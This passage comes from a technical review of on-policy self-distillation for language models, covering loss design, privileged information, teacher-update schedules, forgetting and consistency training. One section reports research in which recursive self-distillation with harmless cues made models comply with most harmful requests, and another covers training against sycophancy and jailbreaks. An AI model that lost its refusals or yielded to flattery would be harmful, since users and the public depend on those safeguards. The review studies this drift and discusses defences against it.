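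3. The program computes the divergence between the two copies' probabilities at each position and averages it over the response.
4. The program updates the student's weights to reduce that average. A stop-gradient keeps the self-teacher out of the update.

For a response of N tokens, the loss is

L = (1/N) · Σₙ KL( p_T(· | x, c, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ),

where p_T and p_S are the self-teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities. Both copies read the same partial response, all of it written by the student. Even a frozen self-teacher therefore gives targets for what the student currently writes, although the weights behind those targets grow older as training goes on.

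Self-distillation gives every token its own target, whereas GRPO gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, OPSD needed one short response per problem, while GRPO used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each.

### How one token's target removes hesitation

Suppose the student has just finished a line of algebra and gives "wait" a probability of 0.30 and "therefore" 0.70. The self-teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives them 0.05 and 0.95.

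| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to KL(teacher ‖ student) | Student minus teacher | Logit moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.30) = −0.09 | +0.25 | Down |
| "therefore" | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.70) = +0.29 | −0.25 | Up |

The contributions add up to a divergence of about 0.20. A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. The slope of this divergence with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, and the update moves the logit against the slope. If the two logits each moved by 0.25, in opposite directions, the probability of "wait" would fall from 0.30 to 0.21.

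Small changes like this matter over a long response. If a response has ten independent points where the model could write "wait", the chance that it does so at least once is 97% when the probability at each point is 0.30, but only 40% when it is 0.05. The student learns to carry on as confidently as a model that has read the solution, but it will not have the solution when it is used.

Reversing the divergence does not help in this example. KL(student ‖ teacher) is about 0.32, and a gradient step to reduce it also lowers the probability of "wait". KL(teacher ‖ student), which has a reputation for preserving alternatives, preserves only those to which the teacher still gives some probability.

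The direction of the KL divergence seemed to affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and tested it on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. KL(teacher ‖ student) raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 41.1%, while KL(student ‖ teacher) lowered it to 35.0%. The competition has only 30 questions, so the first change amounts to little more than one question and the second to about half of one.

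Zhao and colleagues also found that connecting and hedging words, including both "wait" and "therefore", dominated the training signal. In the set-up they chose for Qwen3-1.7B, the average divergence was 0.85 on such words and 0.14 on mathematical ones. They therefore cap the amount that each possible token can add to the divergence. As well as shrinking an update, the cap can stop a term from affecting the student. If the cap were below 0.29 in the example above, the "therefore" term would become a constant, and by our calculation the remaining term would push "wait" slightly up.

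### Training on full solutions

OPSD's first results were good for the smallest model and modest for the others. Zhao and colleagues report that after 100 steps, average accuracy over three mathematics competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 61.2% to 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 61.8% to 63.4% for Qwen3-8B. They warn that performance can collapse if training continues much longer.

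Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested on the same three competitions and trained on problems from the same collection, but got the opposite result. They used five thinking models, which write out long deliberations before answering, and accuracy fell on all five. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most, falling from 37.2% to 30.8% (a 17% relative drop), and OLMo-7B-Think lost the least, falling from 61.2% to 60.4%.

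The two results probably differ because of how the student wrote its training responses. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer directly, and Zhao and colleagues had the student answer directly during training. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, its accuracy hardly changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%. When the student reasoned at length during training, accuracy fell to 53.2%. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), which shares several authors with Kaur and colleagues' paper, reports a similar pattern for SDFT, with losses of 8.3 to 10.8 points when the student reasoned at length.

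A further experiment suggests that showing the teacher the solution causes the damage. When the larger Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B without any privileged information, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher's prompt included the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%. This was distillation from a larger model, not self-distillation, but it shows that on-policy training on short responses is not harmful in itself.

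The harm also depended on how much the teacher saw and how long the student's responses could be. Under self-distillation, showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it a full solution. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better. They did worse than the originals at limits of 32,000 tokens or more, where thinking models usually gain most from deliberation.

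The evidence that reduced hesitation caused the lower accuracy is weaker. With the solution in its prompt, the Qwen3-8B teacher gave "But wait" a much lower probability than the student did, even in a response that was heading for a wrong answer. Its student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens. But under strict self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student, the changes were much smaller. Per 1,000 tokens, checking words fell by 17%, hedging words by about 4% and backtracking words by about 2%. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these changes explain the lower accuracy.

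Less hesitation can also be an improvement. In a chemistry example from Hübotter and colleagues, a GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong answer. The SDPO-trained model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Across their science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's, and its overall accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Hesitation presumably helps most on problems where the first line of reasoning is often wrong, as in competition mathematics.

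Privileged information can also leak into what the student writes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found students justifying their steps by citing a reference solution that was not in their prompt. They propose adjusting the teacher's activations while it scores, to make it less likely to invoke the reference and more likely to reconsider. Both behaviours returned to the original model's rates, and accuracy was higher than with ordinary OPSD.

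### Losing the rarer solutions

In an experiment by Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville that Robert and Qader review, self-distillation raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved in one attempt (pass@1) but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). The privileged information was a response sampled from the student's own correct ones. The student's most common way of solving a problem therefore appears most often as the demonstration, so rare but correct ways receive little support and tend to disappear.

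The choice of divergence may affect how strongly this happens. Suppose the student uses method A 80% of the time and method B 20% of the time, and the self-teacher gives 95% to whichever method its demonstration uses. By our calculation, a student that fully minimised KL(teacher ‖ student) would use method A 77% of the time, because this divergence averages the teacher's probabilities. A student that fully minimised KL(student ‖ teacher) would use it 85% of the time. If that student then produced the next demonstrations, the feedback would raise the share to 89%.

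Token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, is not a reliable sign of how diverse its solutions are. A model can be unsure of each next token and still arrive at the same few solutions. Robert and Qader note that the self-distilled model in this experiment had higher token entropy than a GRPO-trained one, even though its solutions were less diverse. In *E2-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) also saw the student's entropy rise above the teacher's during OPSD and stay there. They attribute this partly to KL(teacher ‖ student), which spreads the student's probability over more tokens, and nothing counteracts this by concentrating it again.

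### Critiques, test results and hints

Privileged information that responds to the student's own errors has given better results than a reference solution. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the correct steps of the student's reasoning word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher with this critique as privileged information than with a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. The critique changed the teacher's predictions only at the student's errors, while the reference solution changed them throughout the response, including where the student was right.

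Hübotter and colleagues showed the teacher the results of running the student's programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with their method, SDPO, and 41.2% with GRPO. They also compared several kinds of privileged information in shorter runs. Test output alone gave 39.9%, a correct attempt by the same model gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. Adding the student's original attempt lowered the result to 44.5%, because it biased the teacher towards that attempt. The method also needs a model that can use error messages. On the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

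The review's main comparison of hints used a stronger model as the teacher. Yu and colleagues found that showing the teacher step-by-step hints raised the student's score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, well above what it was with no privileged information. Showing the teacher only the final answer lowered the student's score.

| What the teacher saw | Result | Was the teacher a copy of the student? |
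|---|---|---|
| Full solution (Kaur and colleagues) | Relative loss of 1% to 17% on five thinking models | Yes |
| Full solution (Kaur and colleagues) | 35.0%, against 39.2% without it | No, a larger model |
| Correct response from the student (Nicolicioiu and colleagues) | pass@1 up 1.5 points, pass@16 down 5.1 | Yes |
| Critique aligned with the student's errors (Kara and Ersoy) | 5.27 points above a full solution | Yes, but a critic model wrote the critique |
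| Test output and the model's own correct attempts (Hübotter and colleagues) | 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO | Yes |
| Step-by-step hints (Yu and colleagues) | 71.3, against 63.0 without them | No, a stronger model |
| Final answer only (Yu and colleagues) | 59.5, against 63.0 without it | No, a stronger model |

Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it unaided. The evidence only partly fits this rule. Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, but in Kaur and colleagues' self-distillation runs it did less harm than a full solution. The student's own correct responses clearly satisfy the rule. Showing them to the teacher helped in SDPO but reduced diversity in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' experiment.

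Most of these experiments also differ in their models, tasks and training settings. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, held those constant and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a frozen self-teacher. The privileged information was a demonstration, a critique of an earlier attempt or a rewording of the question. It came from a larger model, the model itself with an answer checker, or the model itself without one. Changing the kind of information typically changed the per-token KL divergence between the trained and original models by a factor of 7.2, compared with 1.4 for changing its source.

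A larger distance did not reliably mean a better model. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose by as much as 49.5 points, but results from training with demonstrations varied by 42 points depending on their source. On hard mathematics problems, demonstrations from the larger model lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

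Liu and colleagues show the teacher a similar problem with its solution instead of the reference solution, so the teacher has an example of a useful strategy but not the answer. They also switch the direction of the divergence depending on whether the student's entropy is above or below the teacher's. The full method beat OPSD by up to 4.3 points.

### When the teacher follows the student's mistake

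The self-teacher's predictions depend on the student's partial response as well as on the privileged information, and the two can conflict. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Korean geometry problem. The student repeatedly wrote that a dodecagon, which has 12 sides, has 10. At tokens 36 and 180, the self-teacher predicted the digit that would have turned 10 into 12, but at token 314 it predicted the same wrong digit as the student.

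Within a single response, the teacher copy can start to predict an error that the student keeps repeating, even with the correct solution in the teacher's prompt. This has been called teacher drift, though the teacher's weights do not change. Language models learn to continue a text consistently, so each repetition of an error probably makes the next one more likely. The problem doesn't show up in the loss, because once both copies predict the same wrong token, the divergence is close to zero, just as it would be if the student had learned the right one.

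Cho and colleagues then took problems that the student got wrong but the self-teacher could solve, and had the self-teacher continue from progressively longer openings of the student's response. The longer the opening, the less often the self-teacher reached the correct answer. The two copies' predictions also converged earlier in languages with less training data. A long stretch of bad reasoning would be hard to recover from in any case, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. But it suggests that targets late in a wrong response should be trusted less.

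Their remedy cuts the response where the teacher's and student's probabilities have stayed close for several tokens in a row. The self-teacher then completes the solution from that point, and the student trains on the part before the cut only if the completion reaches the correct answer. Across ten languages and three sizes of Qwen3, this raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points over the best alternative. The method requires an answer key and extra text generation. A simpler precaution is to keep training responses short. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from letting the student generate 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024.

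A teacher can also favour bad text that it would rarely write itself. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B to teach a smaller model. The teacher's scores favoured long, repetitive responses, although none of its own responses were severely repetitive. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Training only on responses that finished within the limit reduced the problem and raised accuracy by 3.08 points. This was not self-distillation, but a self-teacher also scores text it did not write, so its scores are worth checking for the same bias.

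### The dispute over forgetting

Training on a new task can damage skills that a model already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Self-distillation should limit the damage, because its targets come from a copy of the model and stay fairly close to what the model already does. On their tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the original model of 0.68 for the self-teacher, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. When they trained one model on three tasks in turn, SDFT preserved its performance on the earlier tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning lost it.

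*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difference. It represents reasoning as paths through a graph. In this simplified setting, self-distillation changes only a small part of the graph, while supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero if they conflict with the new task.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less settled. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming and tested it on four measures of other skills. Its average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO, so SDPO caused slightly less forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better*, another 2026 paper, reported the opposite for models trained on a succession of tasks. According to Robert and Qader, models trained with SDPO specialised quickly and then collapsed, while those trained with GRPO retained more.

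Robert and Qader suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes the most forgetting, self-distillation less, and reinforcement learning with a single reward per response the least. They reason that a target for every token constrains the model more than one reward at the end does. The SDPO result contradicts the claim that self-distillation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but a gap of 0.6 points after training on one task is weak evidence about training on several. Both findings could be right if the forgetting caused by self-distillation builds up from task to task.

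A model's KL divergence from its starting point may not reliably predict how much it forgets. Robert and Qader cite earlier research in which it predicted forgetting. But in Davion and Rui's 27 self-distillation runs, the change in accuracy on older tasks had a correlation of only −0.19 with divergence per token and −0.48 with divergence per response.

Average accuracy on those older tasks never changed by more than 3.0 points, but some individual scores fell further. The largest drops were 8.3 points on an instruction-following test and 6.1 points on a programming test. MMLU scores never changed by more than 0.21 points, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed almost all of the forgetting.

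## When to update the teacher copy in self-distillation

In self-distillation, each training step updates only the student, so the developer must decide when, if ever, to copy the student's new weights to the self-teacher. OPSD never does this, while SDPO and SDFT do it gradually. The choice affects the student's behavior as well as how fast it learns. In some experiments, a badly timed update was followed by the complete loss of the skill the model was learning, and in others, constant updating gradually reduced its refusals of harmful requests.

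### The update rules

In the table, θₜ stands for the student's weights after step t, and φₜ for the self-teacher's.

| Teacher | Weights after step t |
|---|---|
| Frozen | φₜ = θ₀ |
| Periodic | φₜ = θₜ if t is a multiple of M, otherwise φₜ₋₁ |
| Averaged | φₜ = (1 − α) · φₜ₋₁ + α · θₜ |
| Gated | φₜ = θₜ if the student has passed certain tests, otherwise φₜ₋₁ |

Setting M or α to 1 copies the current student into the teacher at every step, so the two differ only in the teacher's access to the privileged information. A small α makes the teacher a running average that moves slowly towards the student.

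A developer can also blend predictions instead of weights. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* calls this a trust-region teacher, and *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) gives its form:

log q = (1 − w) · log p_start + w · log p_current + constant,

where p_start and p_current are the predictions of the starting and current models, both with the privileged information, and w is the current model's share. This costs an extra pass through the starting model at each step, but the starting model never loses its influence on the target.

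These rules are older than language models. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained a network to play Atari games using targets from a separate copy, called the target network, which they updated only at intervals. Mean Teacher, a 2017 method for image recognition, used a running average instead. BYOL later showed that, besides having a slow teacher, the student had to differ from the teacher in structure, or both would settle on a constant output. SimSiam then dropped the average and relied on the stop-gradient. Robert and Qader point out that self-distillation already has the difference BYOL needed, since only the teacher sees the privileged information. Experiments on language models have given conflicting results on whether self-distillation also needs a slow teacher.

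### Twelve schedules over 100 steps

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions under twelve schedules for updating the teacher. As in SDPO, the teacher's prompt included a correct response that the student had sampled for the same question, or feedback on the student's attempt if there was none. (The paper's appendix describes this setup, although Robert and Qader describe the comparison in their review as having no privileged information.) Accuracy is the average over 16 responses to each of 210 test questions.

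| Teacher | Accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Copied every step | Not tested; run stopped at step 16 |
| Copied every 2 steps | 22.5% |
| Copied every 3, 4 or 5 steps | 67.3%, 65.6%, 65.3% |
| Copied every 8, 10 or 20 steps | 59.6%, 66.9%, 62.9% |
| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5% |
| Frozen | 69.7% |
| Averaged, α = 0.1 | 64.5% |
| Averaged, α = 0.04 | 71.3% |

Updating the teacher at every step made sequences grow past 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the researchers soon ended the run. The run with updates every two steps lasted longer, but at step 88 the average response jumped from about 2,600 tokens to 6,700, and the final accuracy was slightly below random guessing among four options. Guo and colleagues call this reference collapse, because the teacher is too close to the student to correct its drift.

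They attribute the success of copying every 50 steps to "isolation periods", in which the teacher does not change and so cannot absorb the student's fluctuations. To test whether the teacher's age alone could explain the result, they compared it with an averaged teacher of the same average age. A teacher copied every M steps is on average (M − 1)/2 steps behind the student, and an averaged one is (1 − α)/α steps behind, so the two match when α = 2/(M + 1), or about 0.04 for M = 50. The averaged teacher reached 71.3%, compared with 75.5% for the periodically copied one.

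That is only one pair of runs, and another pair in the same table had the opposite result. Copying every 20 steps, which corresponds to an α of about 0.095, scored 62.9%, slightly below the 64.5% of the averaged teacher with α = 0.1. The periodic teacher did keep the student's token entropy much steadier in both pairs. But accuracy did not rise steadily with the length of the isolation period, since copying every 3 steps beat copying every 20. The sweep clearly shows that very frequent copying failed in this set-up, but its ranking of the slower schedules is much less certain.

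### What another 200 steps revealed

The researchers then trained for 300 steps.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every 50 steps | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| Averaged, α = 0.04 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| Frozen at the start | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| Frozen from step 100 | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Gated | 80.9% | 80.6% |

The schedule that won the short comparison ended with zero accuracy. Accuracy peaked at step 187 and fell to zero by step 189, when the model began producing repetitive text. Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the copy made at step 150. The student's token entropy was then about 0.98, nearly twice its average over the run, but the schedule copied the unstable student into the teacher anyway. The copies at steps 200 and 250 gave the teacher the weights of a student that had already collapsed.

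One of the control runs supports this account. When the researchers froze the teacher that this run was using at step 100, the model did not collapse. Copying every 50 steps led to collapse with all three random seeds on chemistry, between steps 189 and 230, and with all three on biology, between steps 120 and 170.

A 100-step run could not have exposed the problem. With M = 50, the teacher changes only once before the final test, at step 50, because the copy at step 100 comes too late to affect training. The comparison was therefore between a frozen teacher and one that was updated once. Even if testing had continued after the bad copy, the accuracy would not have looked alarming for more than 35 steps.

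The averaged teacher failed more gently. Each step moves its weights only 4% of the way toward the student's, so no single update can ruin it, but it still absorbs part of every fluctuation in the student. The student's entropy climbed from about 0.7 to 3.0 during the run, and accuracy fell 8.5 points from its peak.

### Copying only after measured progress

Guo and colleagues propose Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh, which copies the student into the teacher only when the student passes three tests at once. They removed each test in turn to see what it contributed.

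| Gate | Requirement for a copy | Result without this gate |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | At least 30 steps since the last copy | 12 copies, 73.1% final accuracy |
| Reward | Average reward over the last 5 steps more than 0.05 above its level at the last copy | 6 copies, collapse at step 218 |
| Length | Longest response over the last 5 steps no more than 3.2 times the average | 4 copies, 77.1% final accuracy |

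The isolation gate stops the teacher from following the student too closely. The reward gate matters most, because it blocks copying the student into the teacher when reward dips or plateaus. Its margin is 0.05 because random variation in the average reward was about 0.02. The length gate catches a student that has started to produce a few extremely long responses while its reward still looks normal. Without this gate, the teacher copied the student one extra time, at step 127, when the longest response was 3.41 times the average.

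The full method made only three copies, at steps 45, 85 and 130. Every copy raises the reward needed for the next one, and the reward cannot exceed 1, so copying has to stop eventually. A fourth copy required an average reward of 0.894, which the student never reached. The gates therefore mostly determined which version of the student to freeze as the teacher. That teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, during which accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%.

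The gated teacher also had the best final accuracy on three other tasks, with the same thresholds.

| Task | Copied every 50 steps | Averaged, α = 0.04 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.0% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Physics | 67.0% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Tool use | 46.7% | 48.1% | 53.6% |

The gated teacher mainly helps the student keep what it has learned. In peak accuracy during the run, it beat the averaged teacher by at most 1.1 points on any of the four tasks. A developer who tests regularly and saves the best checkpoint might therefore get most of the benefit from an ordinary running average, although the peaks were chosen using the test questions, which inflates both methods' scores.

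These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and four tasks with exact answers. The biology test had only 50 questions, and the researchers repeated the runs with other seeds only on chemistry and biology. The reward gate also needs a reliable reward. A developer without an answer key would have to use a weaker signal to decide when to open the gate, possibly one that comes from the model itself.

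### Mathematics results that favour constant updating

A few months earlier, Hübotter and colleagues compared four kinds of teacher on programming problems, and their results broadly agree with the chemistry runs. With three seeds each and training up to step 90, the best accuracy was 36.1% when the teacher was always the current model, 48.8% when it was frozen, 49.3% when it was averaged and 50.6% with the blended predictions. The run with the current model as teacher eventually diverged. The frozen teacher came within two points of the best result, although 90 steps is short compared with the chemistry runs.

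Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, where updating the teacher after every step beat keeping it frozen on competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B, answering without its built-in long-reasoning mode, rose from 19.5% to 65.8% with constant updating, but only to 48.0% with a frozen teacher. Qwen3-4B reached 60.0% with constant updating and 25.3% with a frozen teacher. On the 8B model, the best averaged teacher came close at 65.4%, and the best periodically updated one reached 63.5%, with one run for each schedule.

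Their explanation is that a frozen teacher cannot support habits the student has only recently acquired. They measured the probabilities that the teacher gave to stopping and to reconsidering in a fixed set of wrong solutions. At the end of a wrong solution, the starting teacher gave stopping a 90.4% probability, even with the correct solution in its prompt. After 200 steps of constant updating, this had fallen to 41.3%. At points where the solution went on to reconsider, the probability of the reconsidering word, such as "Wait", rose from 32.8% to 77.4%. The student's new habits were feeding back into its own training targets, but this helped on these problems.

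Constant updating was the worst schedule in two studies and the best in a third. One likely reason is that longer responses were a symptom of failure in the chemistry runs but improved results in the mathematics runs. Average response length on the mathematics competitions grew from about 3,900 tokens to 19,000 as accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B already scores 62.1% with about 18,100 tokens when its long-reasoning mode is on, so much of the gain may come from recovering the model's existing ability to reason at length. Long reasoning presumably helps less on chemistry questions with four options, and the chemistry runs limited responses to 8,192 tokens.

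The teacher also had a stronger external signal in the mathematics runs, where it had a verified solution to every problem. In the other two studies, it usually had one of the student's own successful attempts. Using a fresh external reference to compute every target may partly replace the stabilizing effect of older weights.

Constant updating was not entirely stable on mathematics, either. Qwen3-4B peaked at step 50 and fell to 49.6% by step 200, with responses averaging almost 25,000 tokens. Yin and colleagues prevented this by also training the model on shorter rewrites of its own responses, which they kept only if the answer was correct. With that addition, the model reached 61.9% at step 200.

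Some methods are designed to keep the teacher current without losing its independence. *DualOPSD* (2026) alternates between updating the student and updating the teacher. It builds each target by taking the updated student's log-probabilities and adding the change that the privileged information made to the starting model's log-probabilities. The target can then follow the student's progress while the added correction still comes from frozen weights.

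A student can surpass a frozen teacher. In *EOPSA* (2026), a safety-training method that selects which of the teacher's signals to pass on, the student's safety scores were higher than its frozen teacher's by step 200.

### How harmless cues eroded refusals

Accuracy, entropy and response length can all look healthy while other behaviour drifts. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used the current model as the teacher at every step and gave the teacher only a short, harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They trained without an answer key or reward on 20 harmful requests, all of which the starting models had refused or answered safely.

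In the off-policy version, the teacher wrote the responses, as in context distillation. In the on-policy version, the student wrote them and the teacher scored them. The researchers then measured how often the model complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which it had trained on.

| Model | Version and cue | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Off-policy, "Excellent" | 31% | 97% |
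| Phi-4 14B | Off-policy, "Excellent" | 26% | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | Off-policy, "I like Owls" | 26% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | On-policy, "I like Owls" | 31% | 73% |

With "Excellent" as the cue, the on-policy version reached 47% to 57% compliance on the two models. They call the effect progressive misalignment. Adding either cue to the starting model's prompt had left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so the first teacher was no less safe than the first student. The change came from repetition, and Qwen3 14B reached 97% after only 120 updates, at 20 updates per pass through the requests.

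These figures are close to the worst point of each run, because the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest harmfulness scores on a separate set of validation questions. They excluded checkpoints that produced too much broken text, as the models eventually do if training continues. A developer who stopped at an arbitrary step might see a smaller rise in harmfulness, but might also see no warning of it, since scores on school mathematics and on following instructions did not fall.

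When the cue was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed near its starting level, so constantly updating the teacher does not always make a model less safe. The direction of the drift depends on how the extra context shifts the teacher's predictions. That direction is hard to know in advance, given that a remark about owls had a large effect.

The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with messages from a simulated user, played by a separate frozen model. They instructed the simulated user to be positive and accept refusals, and its first messages praised the model for refusing. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to up to 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy version, the simulated user had to respond positively to whatever the model wrote, so it would praise unsafe responses as well as refusals, and the model's behaviour could change completely without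 drawing any negative feedback.

The choice of training prompts also mattered. In preliminary tests, training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment, but training on some selected harmless prompts did. Mixing harmless prompts with harmful ones did not reliably protect the models. When only 5 of the 20 prompts were harmful, compliance still reached 72% for Qwen3 14B and 90% for Phi-4 14B in the off-policy version, although it fell to 14% for Qwen3 14B in the on-policy version.

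Across six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the rise in compliance increased steadily with model size. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to extra context, which gives the student a stronger signal to learn from. Smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise.

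### How a small shift adds up

The researchers suspect that the cue slightly changes the teacher's predictions and that recursion amplifies the change. They found that the trained model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of its responses. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects those same tokens. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, so a small change in the opening can alter the rest of the response.

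A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how this could work. Suppose the starting model has a 1% chance of opening a response compliantly, and the cue raises the log-odds of that by 0.1. If the teacher is frozen, the student stops at about 1.1%, because it then matches the teacher. If the student instead becomes the next teacher, the cue raises the log-odds by another 0.1. After 50 such rounds, the chance is about 60%.

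On the same assumptions, and if the student always matched its teacher fully, copying every 50 steps would take about 2,500 steps to reach 60%, and an averaged teacher with α = 0.04 would take about 1,250. Both schedules slow the accumulation but don't stop it, whereas blending the predictions with those of the starting model limits it. If each model supplied half, the total shift could never exceed 0.2, however long the training. The calculation illustrates how a shift accumulates but not why it goes in a harmful direction, because a real cue's effect would change as the model changed, and these cues did not increase compliance at first.

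### Whether a slower teacher would prevent it

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy version with "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher frozen at the starting model, and compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the starting teacher's responses slightly lowered compliance. This is good evidence that the loop caused the damage, and that neither the cue nor the 20 requests would have caused it alone.

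But freezing the teacher in that experiment also froze the training text, since the student kept learning from the same 20 safe responses. In on-policy training with a frozen teacher, as in OPSD, the student would write new responses throughout, and the teacher would have to score whatever the student wrote. The experiment did not cover that case. A fixed teacher also doesn't guarantee safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation on harmless tasks made student models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

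Freezing the teacher can also lower final accuracy. It did so by about 8 points on chemistry compared with the gated teacher, and by between 18 and 35 points on competition mathematics compared with constant updating. The two main studies do not show whether any schedule keeps the accuracy gains from updating without the drift in safety. Guo and colleagues did not measure compliance with harmful requests, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested no periodic, averaged or gated teacher and did not train for a useful skill.

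The gates as designed would probably not be enough. They should help by limiting the number of copies, but the reward gate opens when task accuracy improves. Progressive misalignment left the models' other abilities intact, so a student could become more accurate and less safe and still pass every gate.

A more direct safeguard would be to check the teacher's behaviour on harmful requests before using its targets, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) does. It trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when they are disguised, and makes the latest student the teacher at the start of each round. The teacher receives the original request, which it normally refuses, and the method leaves out any example on which the teacher complies. The same test could serve as a fourth gate, blocking a copy whenever the student complied with more held-out harmful requests than the current teacher.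 The gate would also have to compare the student with the starting model, because increases too small to trigger it could otherwise add up over successive copies.

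## Training a model to match its own answer to a cleaner prompt

In self-distillation, the teacher copy usually sees helpful text that the student does not. In consistency training, the student instead sees extra text that should not change the answer, such as flattery, the user's opinion or a jailbreak. The training target is the model's response to the same prompt without that text. Researchers call the prompt with the extra text the wrapped prompt and the one without it the clean prompt.

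The method is suited to reducing sycophancy and jailbreaks because a model often behaves well when asked plainly, so nobody has to write the correct response. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist one kind of misleading text reduced biased reasoning by 86% on tasks outside the training data, and by an average of 37% for other kinds of misleading text.

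### A worked example

The following question, about how inflation affects savings, comes from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026). The right answer is D, that inflation discourages saving. The wrapped version adds an emphatic claim that the answer is C, that inflation forces households to save more. We made up the percentages for illustration.

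| Model's answer | Clean prompt | Wrapped prompt, before training |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 65% |
| D | 70% | 30% |
| A or B | 10% | 5% |

BCT then works like this:

1. The starting model answers the clean prompt. Suppose its response y ends in D.
2. The developer pairs that response with the wrapped prompt.
3. Fine-tuning makes the response more likely by lowering −log π(y | wrapped prompt).

If the developer samples many responses, about 70% of the targets will end in D, and the model will learn to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one. Han and colleagues' version of BCT instead takes one response per question, choosing the most likely token at each step. The target would probably always be D, and training would push the model to be more certain of D than it was without the misleading line.

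Nothing in these steps checks that D is correct. If the model had usually answered C to the clean prompt, BCT would have trained it to answer C even when a user correctly suggested D. The only external signal is the choice of prompt pairs and any filter the developer applies to them.

### Matching words or matching activations

Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared BCT with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Its loss is the average, over layers ℓ and token positions t, of

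‖ h(wrapped prompt, ℓ, t) − h₀(clean prompt, ℓ, t) ‖²,

where h and h₀ are the activations of the current and starting models. A stop-gradient holds h₀ constant.

A preliminary experiment showed why this might work. The researchers overwrote Gemma 2 2B's activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean one, without any training. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting.

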